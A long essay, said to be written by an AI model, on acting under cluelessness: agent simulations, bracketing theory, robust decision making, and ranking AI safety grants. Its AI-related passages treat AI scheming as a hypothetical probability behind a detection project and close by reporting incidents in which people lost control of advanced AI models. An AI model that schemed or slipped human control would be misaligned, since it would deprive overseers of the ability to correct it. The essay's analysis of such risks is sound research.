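In *The Learning Trap*, forum user dan.pandori (2026) tries to get past these conflicting intuitions by simulating agents that act on best guesses and comparing them with agents that accept incomparability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and its code. dan.pandori chose the line of argument, reproduced the results and endorsed the conclusions.

The first of its three models has ten projects of unknown value. The values come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so about half the projects do harm. There is also a safe option worth exactly zero. An agent chooses 500 times, and whenever it tries a project it gets a noisy signal of that project's true value. The simulation ran 300 times with each kind of agent:

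- One agent has precise credences and acts on them. It earned about 661 on average.
- Another has a range of credences and picks at random among the options that maximality permits. It earned about 670, which is not a meaningful difference.
- A third has the same range but takes the safe option unless a project is better than zero on every function. It earned nothing, because it never acted.
- A fourth picks projects at random and never learns. It ended up near zero.

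The cautious agent never tries anything because its ranges start out wide and include zero, so it never gets the evidence that would narrow them. The agent that picks freely starts with eleven permissible options, has fewer than two on average after 100 steps, and ends with one.

This result depends heavily on feedback about a project's true total value, which people lack when the effects stretch over millions of years. The second model removes that feedback. Agents choose once between two actions whose values are equal and opposite, and never see the outcome. In 200,000 trials, the agents that acted on a best guess averaged +0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero and the same as a coin toss. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. But the model makes the guess independent of the truth by design, which guarantees an average of about zero. It does not test whether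 people's guesses about the far future are that bad.

The third model is meant to show how acting makes people aware of new things. A familiar area yields 1 per step. An unfamiliar one yields 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise causes a single harm of 50, after which the agent goes home. One visit reveals which kind it is. Over T steps, compared with staying in the familiar area, a successful visit gains T and an unsuccessful one loses 51, counting the missed step, so exploring is better in expectation whenever p is above 51/(T + 51). That threshold is 0.84 for 10 steps, 0.34 for 100 and 0.09 for 500. If an agent's range for p runs from 0.15 to 0.9 and it has 500 steps, exploring is better on every probability function in that range. Maximality then requires the agent to explore, even without a precise estimate of p.

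DiGiovanni replied under the essay with three objections. He said he had never told anyone to default to inaction, because he thinks impartial reasons don't favour inaction either. He also thought the third model treats learning *something* new as if it were learning everything that could reverse the sign of an action. Finally, he objected that nobody knows how many steps there will be.

The last objection seriously weakens the third model. When p is 0.15, exploring is better only if T is more than 289 steps, so an agent whose estimates of T run from 100 to 500 can't say that exploring is better. The model also assumes that the harm has a known limit and happens only once, whereas the people who worry most about backfiring projects are thinking of permanent harm.

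dan.pandori answered that the remaining disagreement is empirical: how clueless people are, and how hard it is to become less so. St Jules asked what anyone should do about the far future, where feedback might take a thousand years to arrive. dan.pandori suggested making forecasts about the short and medium term and checking how they turn out. That is a sensible way to find out how quickly accuracy falls with distance, although it would take a very long time to find out whether the pattern holds beyond a century. For a funder whose projects produce useful feedback within a few years, the first model is a fair warning against refusing to try anything that has not already been shown to be safe.

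## Setting aside the effects that cannot be weighed

All these proposals are attempts to show that some action is better once every effect is counted. A donor could instead choose based only on the effects they can compare. Most people do roughly this when they give to a malaria charity without considering how the gift might affect people thousands of years from now. Greaves called this approach tempting but mistaken.

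In September 2025, Kollin and colleagues, including Clifton and DiGiovanni, turned the habit of setting aside effects that cannot be weighed into an exact theory called bracketing. It is a different view of what people who care only about consequences should do, not a shortcut for estimating the total. It also doesn't discount the future. An effect next week can be harder to judge than one in a century, and bracketing then sets aside the effect next week.

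### Nets and wishes in numbers

The main example is Mogensen's choice between funding malaria nets and funding wishes for sick children. It has three beneficiaries: a child the nets would save, a sick child who would get a wish, and future people, who count as one. The uncertainty is about whether the world's resources will run out.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they do not |
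|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | +50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | +50 |

The donation affects future people only by changing the probability that resources run out. After a gift to the wish charity, that probability is 0.3. After a gift of nets, which may change the size of the population, the probability, q, could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The nets have a total expected value of 60 − 150q, which ranges from −60 to 30, compared with 6 for the wishes. The nets are better if q is below 0.36 and worse if it is above, so maximality permits either donation.

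The nets are worth between −70 and 20 to future people, and the wishes are worth 5, so the donor can't say which is better for them. If the donor sets future people aside, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

The lower bound of 0.2 is a change from the original example, in which Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3. With their bound, the nets are at best equal to the wishes for future people. Future people would then count against the nets instead of dropping out, and neither version of bracketing would recommend the nets. This is a mistake in the example, not a flaw in the theory, but it shows that moving the end of a range can change what bracketing recommends.

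### One person at a time, or whole groups

In bottom-up bracketing, the donor first checks, for each person, whether the same option is at least as good for them under every probability function. If not, the donor sets that person aside. The donor then adds up the welfare of everyone who is left and compares the options by the maximality rule.

In top-down bracketing, the donor starts by looking for groups whose combined welfare can be compared on all the functions, and keeps those that would become incomparable if anyone else were added. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. In the donation example, the only such group is the two children, so the nets rank higher under both versions.

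Both versions can also fail to give an answer. Suppose a gift to Ann helps her only if some claim is true, an equally valuable gift to Ben helps him only if the claim is false, and the probability of the claim could be anything from 0 to 1. We can tell which gift is better for Ann and which is better for Ben, so neither person is set aside, but we cannot tell which gift does more good.

Kollin and colleagues use another case to choose between the two versions. The probability of the claim again ranges from 0 to 1, and the numbers are the welfare levels of Ann, Ben and Cara, in that order.

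| Plan | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Y | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Y does more good in total whether or not the claim is true, but bottom-up bracketing leads the donor to choose X. Ann is certain to be better off with X. Ben's expected welfare is higher with X only if the probability of the claim is above 2/3, and Cara's only if it is below 1/3. The donor therefore sets Ben and Cara aside and chooses X because Ann gains one unit. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option with a better total in every state of the world. Top-down bracketing leads the donor to choose Y, because the totals for the three people as a group can be compared.

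Kollin and colleagues argue that using the bottom-up version only when the overall totals are incomparable does not solve its problem. Suppose a fourth person's welfare is uncertain enough to make those totals incomparable. The donor then sets aside everybody except Ann again and chooses X, even though Y is certain to be better for Ann, Ben and Cara taken together.

Top-down bracketing also has an odd result. Suppose Ann and Ben live in one village and Cara and Dan in another, and Dan gets the same as Ann from each plan. Top-down bracketing chooses X for either village alone, but Y for the two together, by 20 to 12. The paper's reply is that Ben and Cara create a strong reason for Y when they are in the same group. That seems right, since one of them gets 20 from Y whatever happens, and this is visible only when the villages are considered together.

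### A defence of starting with individuals

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a prize-winner in the August competition, accepts the choice of X because Ann would object to Y and nobody would object to X. Ben and Cara would not object to either plan, because someone who knew only what the donor knows, and cared only about Ben or only about Cara, could reasonably choose either. The essay argues that if altruism is concern for particular people, the donor should work out what is better for each person before adding anything up.

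The essay supports this with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. In an endless line of people, there is exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive. If each of them becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at every level, so someone who looks only at the list of levels would see no improvement, although everybody's life is much better. Impartial Partially claims only that comparing lives one by one preserves information that anonymous lists can lose, not that the example proves the bottom-up version right.

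But nobody in Kagan's line does worse, whereas choosing X is certain to leave somebody much worse off. Mogensen, who judged the essay, suggested giving the name Twiggy to whoever would get 20 from Y. Twiggy is certain to be worse off with X. If we describe the people this way, we don't need to set anybody aside, and we choose Y even under bottom-up bracketing.

The case for Y does not depend on the name "Twiggy", which may sound like a trick because it refers to Ben in one case and Cara in the other. Suppose Ben and Cara could agree beforehand to share whatever they got. Each would get 10 from Y and only 5 from X, so both would want Y. It is hard to believe that the donor should choose X just because Ben and Cara had no chance to make this agreement. For anyone who cares about how much good an action does, the top-down version looks safer.

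### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions can produce circular rankings of options. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, the probability of the claim again ranges from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Ann | Ben, if the claim is true | Ben, if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| M | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| N | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether L or M is better for Ben, so we set the effects on him aside and choose L, which is better for Ann. It is also unclear whether M or N is better for Ben, so we choose M, which is better for Ann. But N is better for Ben than L by 8 or 10, depending on whether the claim is true, and either gain outweighs Ann's loss of 2. So L beats M, M beats N, and N beats L.

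Some philosophers think such a circle is impossible because of what "better than" means. Kollin and colleagues reply that their ranking can describe which of two options to choose without describing which is better. When someone must choose among all three plans at once, they rule out an option only if a rival beats both it and everything it beats. This rules out none of the three, so all are permissible. M is therefore impermissible when L is the only alternative but becomes permissible when N is added, even though M beats N.

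A more serious worry is that someone could exploit a person with circular rankings. Suppose you have L and will get up to three offers, which end as soon as you accept one. The first is to swap L for L−, which is slightly worse for both Ann and Ben. If you refuse, you can swap L for M, and if you refuse that, you can swap L for N.

You can work out what to do by starting from the end. At the last offer you would take N, because N beats L. The second offer is therefore a choice between M and N, and you would take M. That makes the first offer a choice between L− and M. L− beats M for the same reason L does, so you accept L−, although you could have kept L without giving anything up.

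The proposed solution is to compare total welfare first, wherever it can be compared, and then to use bracketing only on the plans that remain. N has a higher total than L on every probability function, by between 6 and 8, which rules out keeping L to the end. L− is ruled out too. Bracketing favours M over N, so you refuse L− and take M.

This prevents the exploitation, but it means refusing L− for M even though bracketing would favour L− in a straight choice between the two. The paper accepts this because bracketing is meant to add to ordinary consequentialism without ever overruling it.

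Kollin and colleagues are less confident about how their rule deals with new information. A study of population growth might show that future people would gain from the nets, which would bring those people back into the comparison. They suspect their rule would sometimes fail to recommend such research even when it seemed clearly worthwhile.

### No reason, or reasons that nobody can weigh

A cheaper office for project A was too small a bonus to settle the choice between A and B. The nets' lead of 9 is also small compared with the uncertainty about future people, yet under bracketing it settles the choice. An objection from the philosopher Brian Hedden applies here. If neither option is better for future people, it doesn't follow that the reasons on their behalf are evenly balanced, so a small extra reason for one option need not settle the choice.

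Kollin and colleagues answer that this assumes what is in dispute. In the bottom-up version, someone for whom neither option is better provides no reason to choose either. But Hedden would deny this. Their main positive argument for bracketing is that it gives the same answer as common sense in cases like the nets. DiGiovanni's own casino example was a criticism of this kind of reasoning. *Impartial Partially* appeals to individual complaints to try to find an independent reason for bracketing, which is probably what the theory needs most.

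In a passage that Impartial Partially quotes, DiGiovanni says he still cares about the effects he has set aside. So he is not sure that the case for acting is as strong as it would be if those effects cancelled out.

Impartial Partially replies with a case of ordinary risk. Suppose an action saves a life and its distant effects are equally likely to be enormously good or equally bad. Those effects will in fact favour one side, but this does not make saving the life less urgent. The comparison is useful, but the donor in that case has a justified estimate that the distant effects add nothing on average, which a clueless donor lacks. It seems reasonable to follow bracketing when nothing else is at stake and to give it less weight against, say, a promise.

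### Who or what counts as a beneficiary

DiGiovanni also worried that people could divide up the effects to suit themselves. One donor might be confident that nets save children and clueless about everything else. Another might be confident that the nets make a particular wonderful future less likely, by slightly raising the risk of extinction, and clueless about everything else, including the other futures. The first donor would fund the nets and the second would not.

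Deciding in advance what counts as a beneficiary solves part of this problem. If the units are people, the donor has to consider everything that might happen to each person and can't pick out one hopeful or frightening possibility. The top-down version also considers every group that qualifies, so nobody can choose a convenient one. But Impartial Partially asks why one person should be able to veto the verdict for a group containing almost everyone. This can happen when the single person and the larger group both count as groups that can't be enlarged.

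The choice of charity also affects who will be born. Clifton points out that one enormous group of happy people would exist only if the donor chose the nets, and another only if the donor chose the wishes. If existing with a good life is better for someone than never existing, each charity is better for a different group, and top-down bracketing gives no answer.

Clifton's alternative is to count regions of space and time instead of people. A small region in the year 3000 might contain a happy person after either donation, and nobody knows which donation makes this more likely, so the donor can set the region aside. Counting regions makes bracketing more likely to yield a recommendation. But Clifton admits that regions, unlike people, don't seem to matter morally.

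*Impartial Partially* considers effects person by person and accepts that this will sometimes give no answer about what to do. Suppose a donation saves Mel from malaria, which is worth 5 to her, but might also cause Alice to exist, with a terrible life worth −10. If the probability that Alice will exist could be anything from 0 to 1, the donation's expected value could be anything from −5 to +5, and the donor may either give or not. *Impartial Partially* treats this as the correct result.

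This result may also be very common. St Jules, commenting on the essay, expected that huge numbers of possible people would count in favour of each option, so bottom-up bracketing would rarely recommend anything in practice. He suggested matching the possible people in one future with similar people in the other, perhaps by common ancestry, and treating each pair as a single beneficiary. Impartial Partially argues that inventing such counterparts makes no sense for a theory about particular people. Bottom-up bracketing, the version with the best moral motivation, may therefore often leave the donor as clueless as before.

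### Near-term causes and AI safety

If bracketing can be made to work, Kollin and colleagues think it favours near-term causes over longtermist ones. People are usually more clueless about distant effects than about near ones. The donor can therefore set most future people aside and choose based on what happens to the people whose gains can be compared.

The authors don't think longtermists can escape this problem by trying to prevent lock-in, even if it is clear which lasting outcomes would be good. For example, studying new pathogens to prevent pandemics might help somebody build a biological weapon. This part of the case depends on distant effects being as hard to judge as the unawareness argument implies. Someone who is confident that a project makes extinction less likely, and that extinction would be bad, has no reason to set aside its effects on future people.

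A donor who prefers near-term causes also has to count the unintended effects that can be estimated. If they can estimate what happens to Tomasik's chickens over the next few decades, that effect belongs in the comparison, and it may change the conclusion about saving lives.

If we set aside the effects that cannot be weighed, the case for AI safety depends largely on how soon the danger might arrive. Ben West pointed out that an AI catastrophe could kill the people who receive bed nets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million project lowers the chance of everyone dying in the next decade by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, the project would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. That is cheaper than Greaves's figure of $3,000 per life saved with bed nets, even without counting future generations.

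Under bracketing, this benefit counts only if the donor knows that the project lowers the risk. If the project might do anything from lowering the risk by three in a million to raising it by one in a million, bracketing sets aside the 8,000 lives along with the far future. DiGiovanni replied to West that he doubts anyone can identify a project that lowers the risk in expectation. He also expected the best work on animal welfare to do more good for the money anyway, with the far future set aside.

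Smaller benefits may be easier to count despite the uncertain effects. Project B, which trains models to report their own mistakes, could help a patient next month who would otherwise have followed bad medical advice. Project C, which improves security, could stop criminals from stealing somebody's savings. Both might also speed up AI development and so change the chance of a catastrophe that would kill the patient too. For somebody with forty years left, a one-in-a-million change in the chance of dying soon is worth about 21 minutes of life, and good medical advice is easily worth more than that. A one-in-a-thousand change is worth about 15 days, which many ordinary benefits would not outweigh.

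Kollin and colleagues suggest that the beneficiaries should perhaps be short episodes in a life rather than whole lives. The patient's next month would then count separately from the next decade, so the benefit of good advice would remain even if the effect on catastrophe risk were completely unclear. Projects B and C would keep some of their value. Project A, which develops ways to detect scheming, would keep very little unless the funder could say that it makes a catastrophe less likely, since that is its main purpose.

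## How analysts search for options that hold up across scenarios

A water agency has to plan for the next thirty years of weather even though nobody can predict it. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values that a decision needs. They have developed practical methods for dealing with it, mostly without reference to philosophical work on cluelessness. The best known of these methods is robust decision making.

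### Running the analysis backward

Robust decision making began in the early 1990s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper recall that Lempert was then studying climate change and Popper was studying Eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could help people prepare for future wars. In 2003, the three applied the method to sustainable development in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*.

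Analysts usually predict first and choose afterwards. If the prediction is wrong, the choice may be wrong too, and if people dispute the prediction, they may never get as far as choosing. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a procedure that starts from the plan instead:

1. Agree on the goals, on what is uncertain, and on one or more plans to test. Often the first is the plan already in place.
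2. Run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. Search the results for the combinations of conditions in which a plan fails.
4. Revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and compare what the new version gains with what it costs.
5. Repeat until the people in charge settle on a plan.

RAND used this procedure in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law that required the government to cover insurers' largest losses from terrorism. Nobody knew whether the law would cost taxpayers money or save it. The analysts ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack that caused more than $40 billion in losses and the amount a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress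 would pay those owners nothing, and so had concluded that the law would be expensive. If they had assumed almost any other amount, they would have concluded that it saved money.

The same approach could help the funder choosing among projects A, B, C and D. Project A (detecting scheming) is better than project B (training models to report their mistakes) only if the probability of scheming is above 0.375, so the funder just needs to judge whether it is above or below that figure. A funder whose credences run from 0.1 to 0.6 can't make that judgment. Robust decision making is good at identifying which uncertainty matters, but sometimes nobody can resolve that uncertainty.

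### A water plan and 200 possible futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan aimed to increase the use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases, each with its own assumptions about factors such as the climate and the price of imported water. The agency counted a case as a failure if the plan's total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

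The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Only three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, and only when they occurred together: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less water soaking into the ground, and larger-than-expected effects of climate change on imported water.

| Plan | High-cost cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan | about 120 |
| Same first steps, with a check every five years and changes if needed | about 30 |
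| The same, with more recycling and more storage of surplus water from the start | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these. Adopting every improvement at once could have removed nearly all the remaining failures, but would have been harder to carry out. Most of the gain came from being ready to change course, the option value discussed earlier. This works for a water agency because it can easily measure a gap between supply and demand, but scheming by an AI system is not easy to measure.

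Failure in 120 out of 200 cases doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, because the analysts varied their assumptions over plausible ranges without estimating how likely each combination was. A study of the Colorado River shows how misleading such a count can be. Analysts tested 332 possible sequences of river flow, and the Colorado River Water Users Association published their slides (CRWUA, 2021). In 30 of the sequences, or 9%, Lake Powell fell below the level needed to generate hydropower at some point before the end of 2026. But failure became likely once the river's average flow fell to 11.4 million acre-feet a year, and the average over the previous five years had been 11.5 million. This threshold was more useful than the count because people could compare it with the river's recent flow.

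The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the big dams on the river, has since stopped relying on best guesses about the river's future. The water blog Coyote Gulch (2025) quotes Carly Jerla, who heads the bureau's long-term planning, as saying that the earlier policies "weren't robust enough" and kept the bureau in "Band-Aid mode".

### Good enough under most assumptions

Lempert and his colleagues sometimes describe their method as a way to set out a decision and leave the choice to others, but they also recommend a rule for choosing, now known as robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, define it as asking what result would be good enough and picking the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. This rule is less strict than requiring an acceptable result in every scenario.

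Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, were among the first philosophers to examine robust satisficing closely. They see the appeal of taking into account how many probability functions an option does well on. Maximality can permit a plan that is best according to your best guess but disastrous according to other probabilities that the evidence allows. The cautious rule of ranking options only by their lowest expected value gives too much influence to the most pessimistic probability function.

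It is unclear what "how many" means here, because there are infinitely many numbers between 0.1 and 0.6. The funder needs some way of measuring parts of the range. If they give equal weight to parts of equal length, 60% of the range lies above 0.3. If this means there is a 60% chance that the right probability of scheming is above 0.3, the funder can average over the range to get a single probability, 0.35. They could then maximise expected value and choose B. But the range was meant to express that no single number was justified.

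Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply. When you roll a die, exactly one face comes up, so you can ask how likely each face is. But many defenders of representors think no single function in the set is the right one, because the evidence supports only the set as a whole. If they are right, the size of a part of the set is not the probability of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade. Planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests there is a right answer they haven't found. The reply also doesn't work for someone who counts possible futures, as in the 200 water cases, because exactly one future will happen.

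Mogensen and Thorstad also looked for evidence that robust satisficing leads to good decisions, and found little. The methods are only a few decades old, and the long-term results of decisions made with them are not yet known. Existing studies cover how officials use the methods and what they think of them. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether it seems a sensible way to choose.

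Mogensen and Thorstad do not find that choosing options that hold up across scenarios protects against scenarios nobody has thought of. They mention, without endorsing it, the argument that an option that does acceptably in every scenario people can imagine is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in the scenarios they can't. Engineers reason somewhat like this when they build a bridge to carry several times the expected load, but the argument is more plausible for bridges because they mostly fail in familiar ways.

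### Why settle for good enough?

Robust satisficing chooses the option that is good enough under the widest range of assumptions. Someone who cares about robustness could equally well choose the option that is *best* under the widest range. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to two voting systems in which the probability functions are the voters. Choosing the option that is most often best is like having each voter back only its favourite. Robust satisficing is like having each voter approve every option that is good enough, then choosing the option with the most approvals.

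The table shows the results of applying both systems to the funder's projects, including projects C (security) and D (handing safety research over to AI models). Each figure is the share of the range from 0.1 to 0.6 over which the project passes the test.

| Project | Has the highest expected value | Expected value at least 3 | Expected value at least 4 | Expected value at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
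| A | 45% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 29% | 80% | 47% | 13% |
| C | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 26% | 43% | 33% | 22% |

Project A wins the first election with 45%. Suppose its team instead submits two slightly different versions, each of which is best on half of A's part of the range. Each version gets 22.5%, so B wins with 29%, although B has not changed. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a serious fault because almost any policy can be split into endless versions. Approval voting avoids the problem as long as the standard for "good enough" stays fixed, because both versions of A can receive the same approvals.

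RAND's analysts usually define "good enough" as small regret compared with the best alternative in the same future. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this standard, like minimax regret, can give a different answer when somebody adds or removes an option. They also think it is poorly suited to catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have stopped it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. They prefer a fixed standard for decisions about such risks.

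A drawback of a fixed standard is that the top project changes with the level chosen. In the table, C ranks first if the standard is 3, B if it is 4, and D if it is 5, even though D is the only project that can do harm. The ranking also depends on how the funder measures the range. If the funder uses odds instead of probabilities, A is worth at least 5 on 36% of the range and D on 11%, so A would rank first at a standard of 5.

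The rule can also rank C equal to the mixture of A and B that is better at every probability. If the standard is 3, for example, both pass at every probability. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the rule only as a first filter, then discarding any option that is clearly worse than another that passed, which would eliminate C. They admit that the analogy with voting may not favour satisficing in the end, because other voting systems might do better than approval voting without needing a standard.

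### Measures that disagree

Engineers have found the same kind of disagreement when they compare real plans. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain it by breaking the calculation into three steps. The analyst first decides what to record in each scenario, which might be the result, the regret, or whether the result was acceptable. The analyst then chooses which scenarios to count, such as only the worst one or all of them. Finally, the analyst combines the remaining values into one number, such as an average or a measure of how much the results vary. Two analysts who differ at any step can rank the same plans differently.

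McPhail and colleagues tested this account on water supply in Adelaide, the management of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection for an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine. They also describe earlier comparisons. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman et al., 2015) compared two measures based on regret with two based on acceptable results. The choice of measure could change which plan ranked first, though the two regret measures tended to agree. In a 2007 comparison by Lempert and Collins, however, three different approaches led to similar results.

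How much the measures disagree depends partly on the plans being compared. If one plan is much better than the others in every scenario, any reasonable measure will rank it first. The difficult cases are like the funder's, where A, B and D are each best in some scenario. McPhail and colleagues advise people to choose a measure that fits their attitude to risk, and to decide whether they care about absolute results or results relative to the alternatives. This is sound advice, but it means that whether a project counts as robust depends partly on the preferences of the person who chose the measure.

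### Early lists of goals for AI

Funders of AI governance (the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use AI) were also looking for robust options, though with much simpler methods. Luke Muehlhauser worked on these grants at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he explained why the foundation had found it hard to choose what to support. It needed intermediate goals, meaning changes that a grant could bring about and that would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. For many candidate goals, nobody could say whether achieving them would help or do harm.

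One of Muehlhauser's examples was faster economic growth, which might help by making politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, or do harm by leaving less time to find ways of controlling powerful AI. He called this uncertainty about whether a goal is good or bad "sign uncertainty", and pointed out that it can greatly reduce the expected value of pursuing the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that achieving a goal has a 55% chance of being worth +10 and a 45% chance of being worth −10. Its expected value is only +1, and a grant that might not achieve the goal is worth even less. So the foundation put much of its money into research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing.

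Muehlhauser later reported no agreement even on making governments generally better informed about AI policy, though some of the doubters expected this to make little difference rather than to do harm.

Holden Karnofsky was more hopeful. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he contrasted two ways of thinking about advanced AI. People who emphasise caution worry most about misaligned AI and want to avoid a rushed transition. Those who emphasise competition are most concerned with who will control the technology, and want it to be the right country or company. Karnofsky feared that too many people would find the competitive view attractive. He thought more research was needed to decide between the two, but he also listed "robustly helpful actions" that seemed likely to be good either way, including alignment research, strategy research,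 and efforts to spread ideas and build communities.

"Robustly" here means good on either of two broad views, a narrower range than the 200 futures considered for a water plan. It also leaves out West's worry that warnings about AI attract people to building it, which would be bad on both views.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) went to 229 people with relevant knowledge in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. They gave their "theory of victory", or main plan for how humanity could manage advanced AI well, and said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. The funding questions were well chosen for finding disagreements about whether a goal is helpful or harmful, because somebody who thinks a goal is harmful should be unhappy to see it funded.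 But the public announcement doesn't list which goals divided people in this way, and Rethink Priorities asked readers of the results to follow a policy on sharing them, which limits what outsiders can learn.

Experts agreed much more readily about the precautions AI companies should take. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and found overwhelming support for practices such as assessing risks before releasing a model and letting outsiders audit it. Agreeing that a company should check its product is easier than agreeing on questions such as whether one country should try to get ahead of another.

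### Rankings from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have concentrated on research. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability, meaning how likely further work was to make progress. The specialists rated early warning and monitoring especially highly. Promising areas in the conference version included tests for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and deception, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of AI agents.

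This is useful to a funder who already believes that such research does good, but less useful for testing that belief, because research that would achieve nothing and research that would backfire can both get a low score for importance.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a meeting of scientists from several countries that spring. It covers research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems in use. The topics range from audits and secure testing facilities to estimates of the risk that people lose control of AI. Agreement across countries has some value because the participants' governments compete with each other. But a long list of topics that everybody can accept doesn't rank them, and it may leave out anything that one side considers dangerous.

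Rankings also depend on the criterion. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* lists the ten most important priorities and, separately, the ten most cost-effective. Shared tools and ways of responding to incidents rank well on the cost-effectiveness list. Large projects that need governments or major institutions tend to rank better on importance, and many of those are among the hardest to carry out. A funder with a few million dollars and a government with a few billion could reasonably use different lists.

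Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing judgements across scenarios. They asked experts to assess 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. According to MIT Sloan, the experts considered one future in which organisations and governments carried on as usual and another in which they took practical steps to reduce the risks. Even with those steps, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. These risks remain a concern in both futures, which is a reason to keep looking for ways to reduce them, though it doesn't show that any particular project would succeed.

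### Deep-uncertainty methods for advanced AI

Several writers have proposed applying the planners' methods to AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the few that look most likely. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes a similar case, partly because AI governance involves people and institutions as well as technology.

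*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to organise scenarios, and warns against optimising plans for one predicted date. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course the technology takes, and on keeping its options open. They propose neither winning the race to advanced AI nor slowing it down. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought members of Congress and experts together to discuss "no-regrets" actions, which are supposed to be worth taking however things turn out.

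*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Governments would write a broad set of AI crisis scenarios and list the capabilities each would require, much as the US emergency agency FEMA already does for other disasters. Paying for the whole list would cost far too much, so planners would favour capabilities valuable in many scenarios, along with cheap protection against the worst ones. They would also agree in advance on warning signs that would make them revise the list.

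The two criteria can favour different options. In the funder's example, C is valuable in both scenarios. A is useless if models never scheme, but it might qualify as protection against a severe future if it is cheap enough. Using both criteria therefore allows for some options that help in only some scenarios.

These are mainly proposals for how to plan, and do not include results like the 120 failures in California. RAND could test the water plan because it had a model that calculated costs from assumptions about rain and prices. Nobody has a comparable model of how a research grant would affect the behaviour of AI companies, rival governments and the AI systems themselves. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* treats the remaining task as modest, since governments need only a sufficiently broad set of scenarios. But finding such a set is the hard part for someone who takes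 unawareness seriously, because a computer can combine known factors in thousands of ways but can't add one that the modellers left out.

### What expert agreement is worth

Without such a model, people tend to ask experts instead, so it matters whether agreement among experts is a sign of robustness. Suppose each of 53 experts has a 60% chance of being right about whether a project helps. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each expert instead follows one of three leading thinkers, in roughly equal numbers, and each thinker independently has a 60% chance of being right, the figure falls to about 65%. And if a bias common in the field gives each expert only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 7% of the time, even if the experts are otherwise independent.

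Experts on AI safety read many of the same papers and often know each other. Most chose the field because they thought its work was useful, so we should expect them to say it is. Some surveys also show people the group's answers and let them revise their own, which can improve careless answers but makes the final ones less independent. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a survey of 29 European experts that looked for tensions between their views instead. That seems a better way to find the conditions in which a policy would fail.

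Agreement can also go out of date. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security experts about AI, and many said they had already had to revise their predictions in the preceding months. Soon after the survey closed, people lost control of advanced AI models in several incidents.

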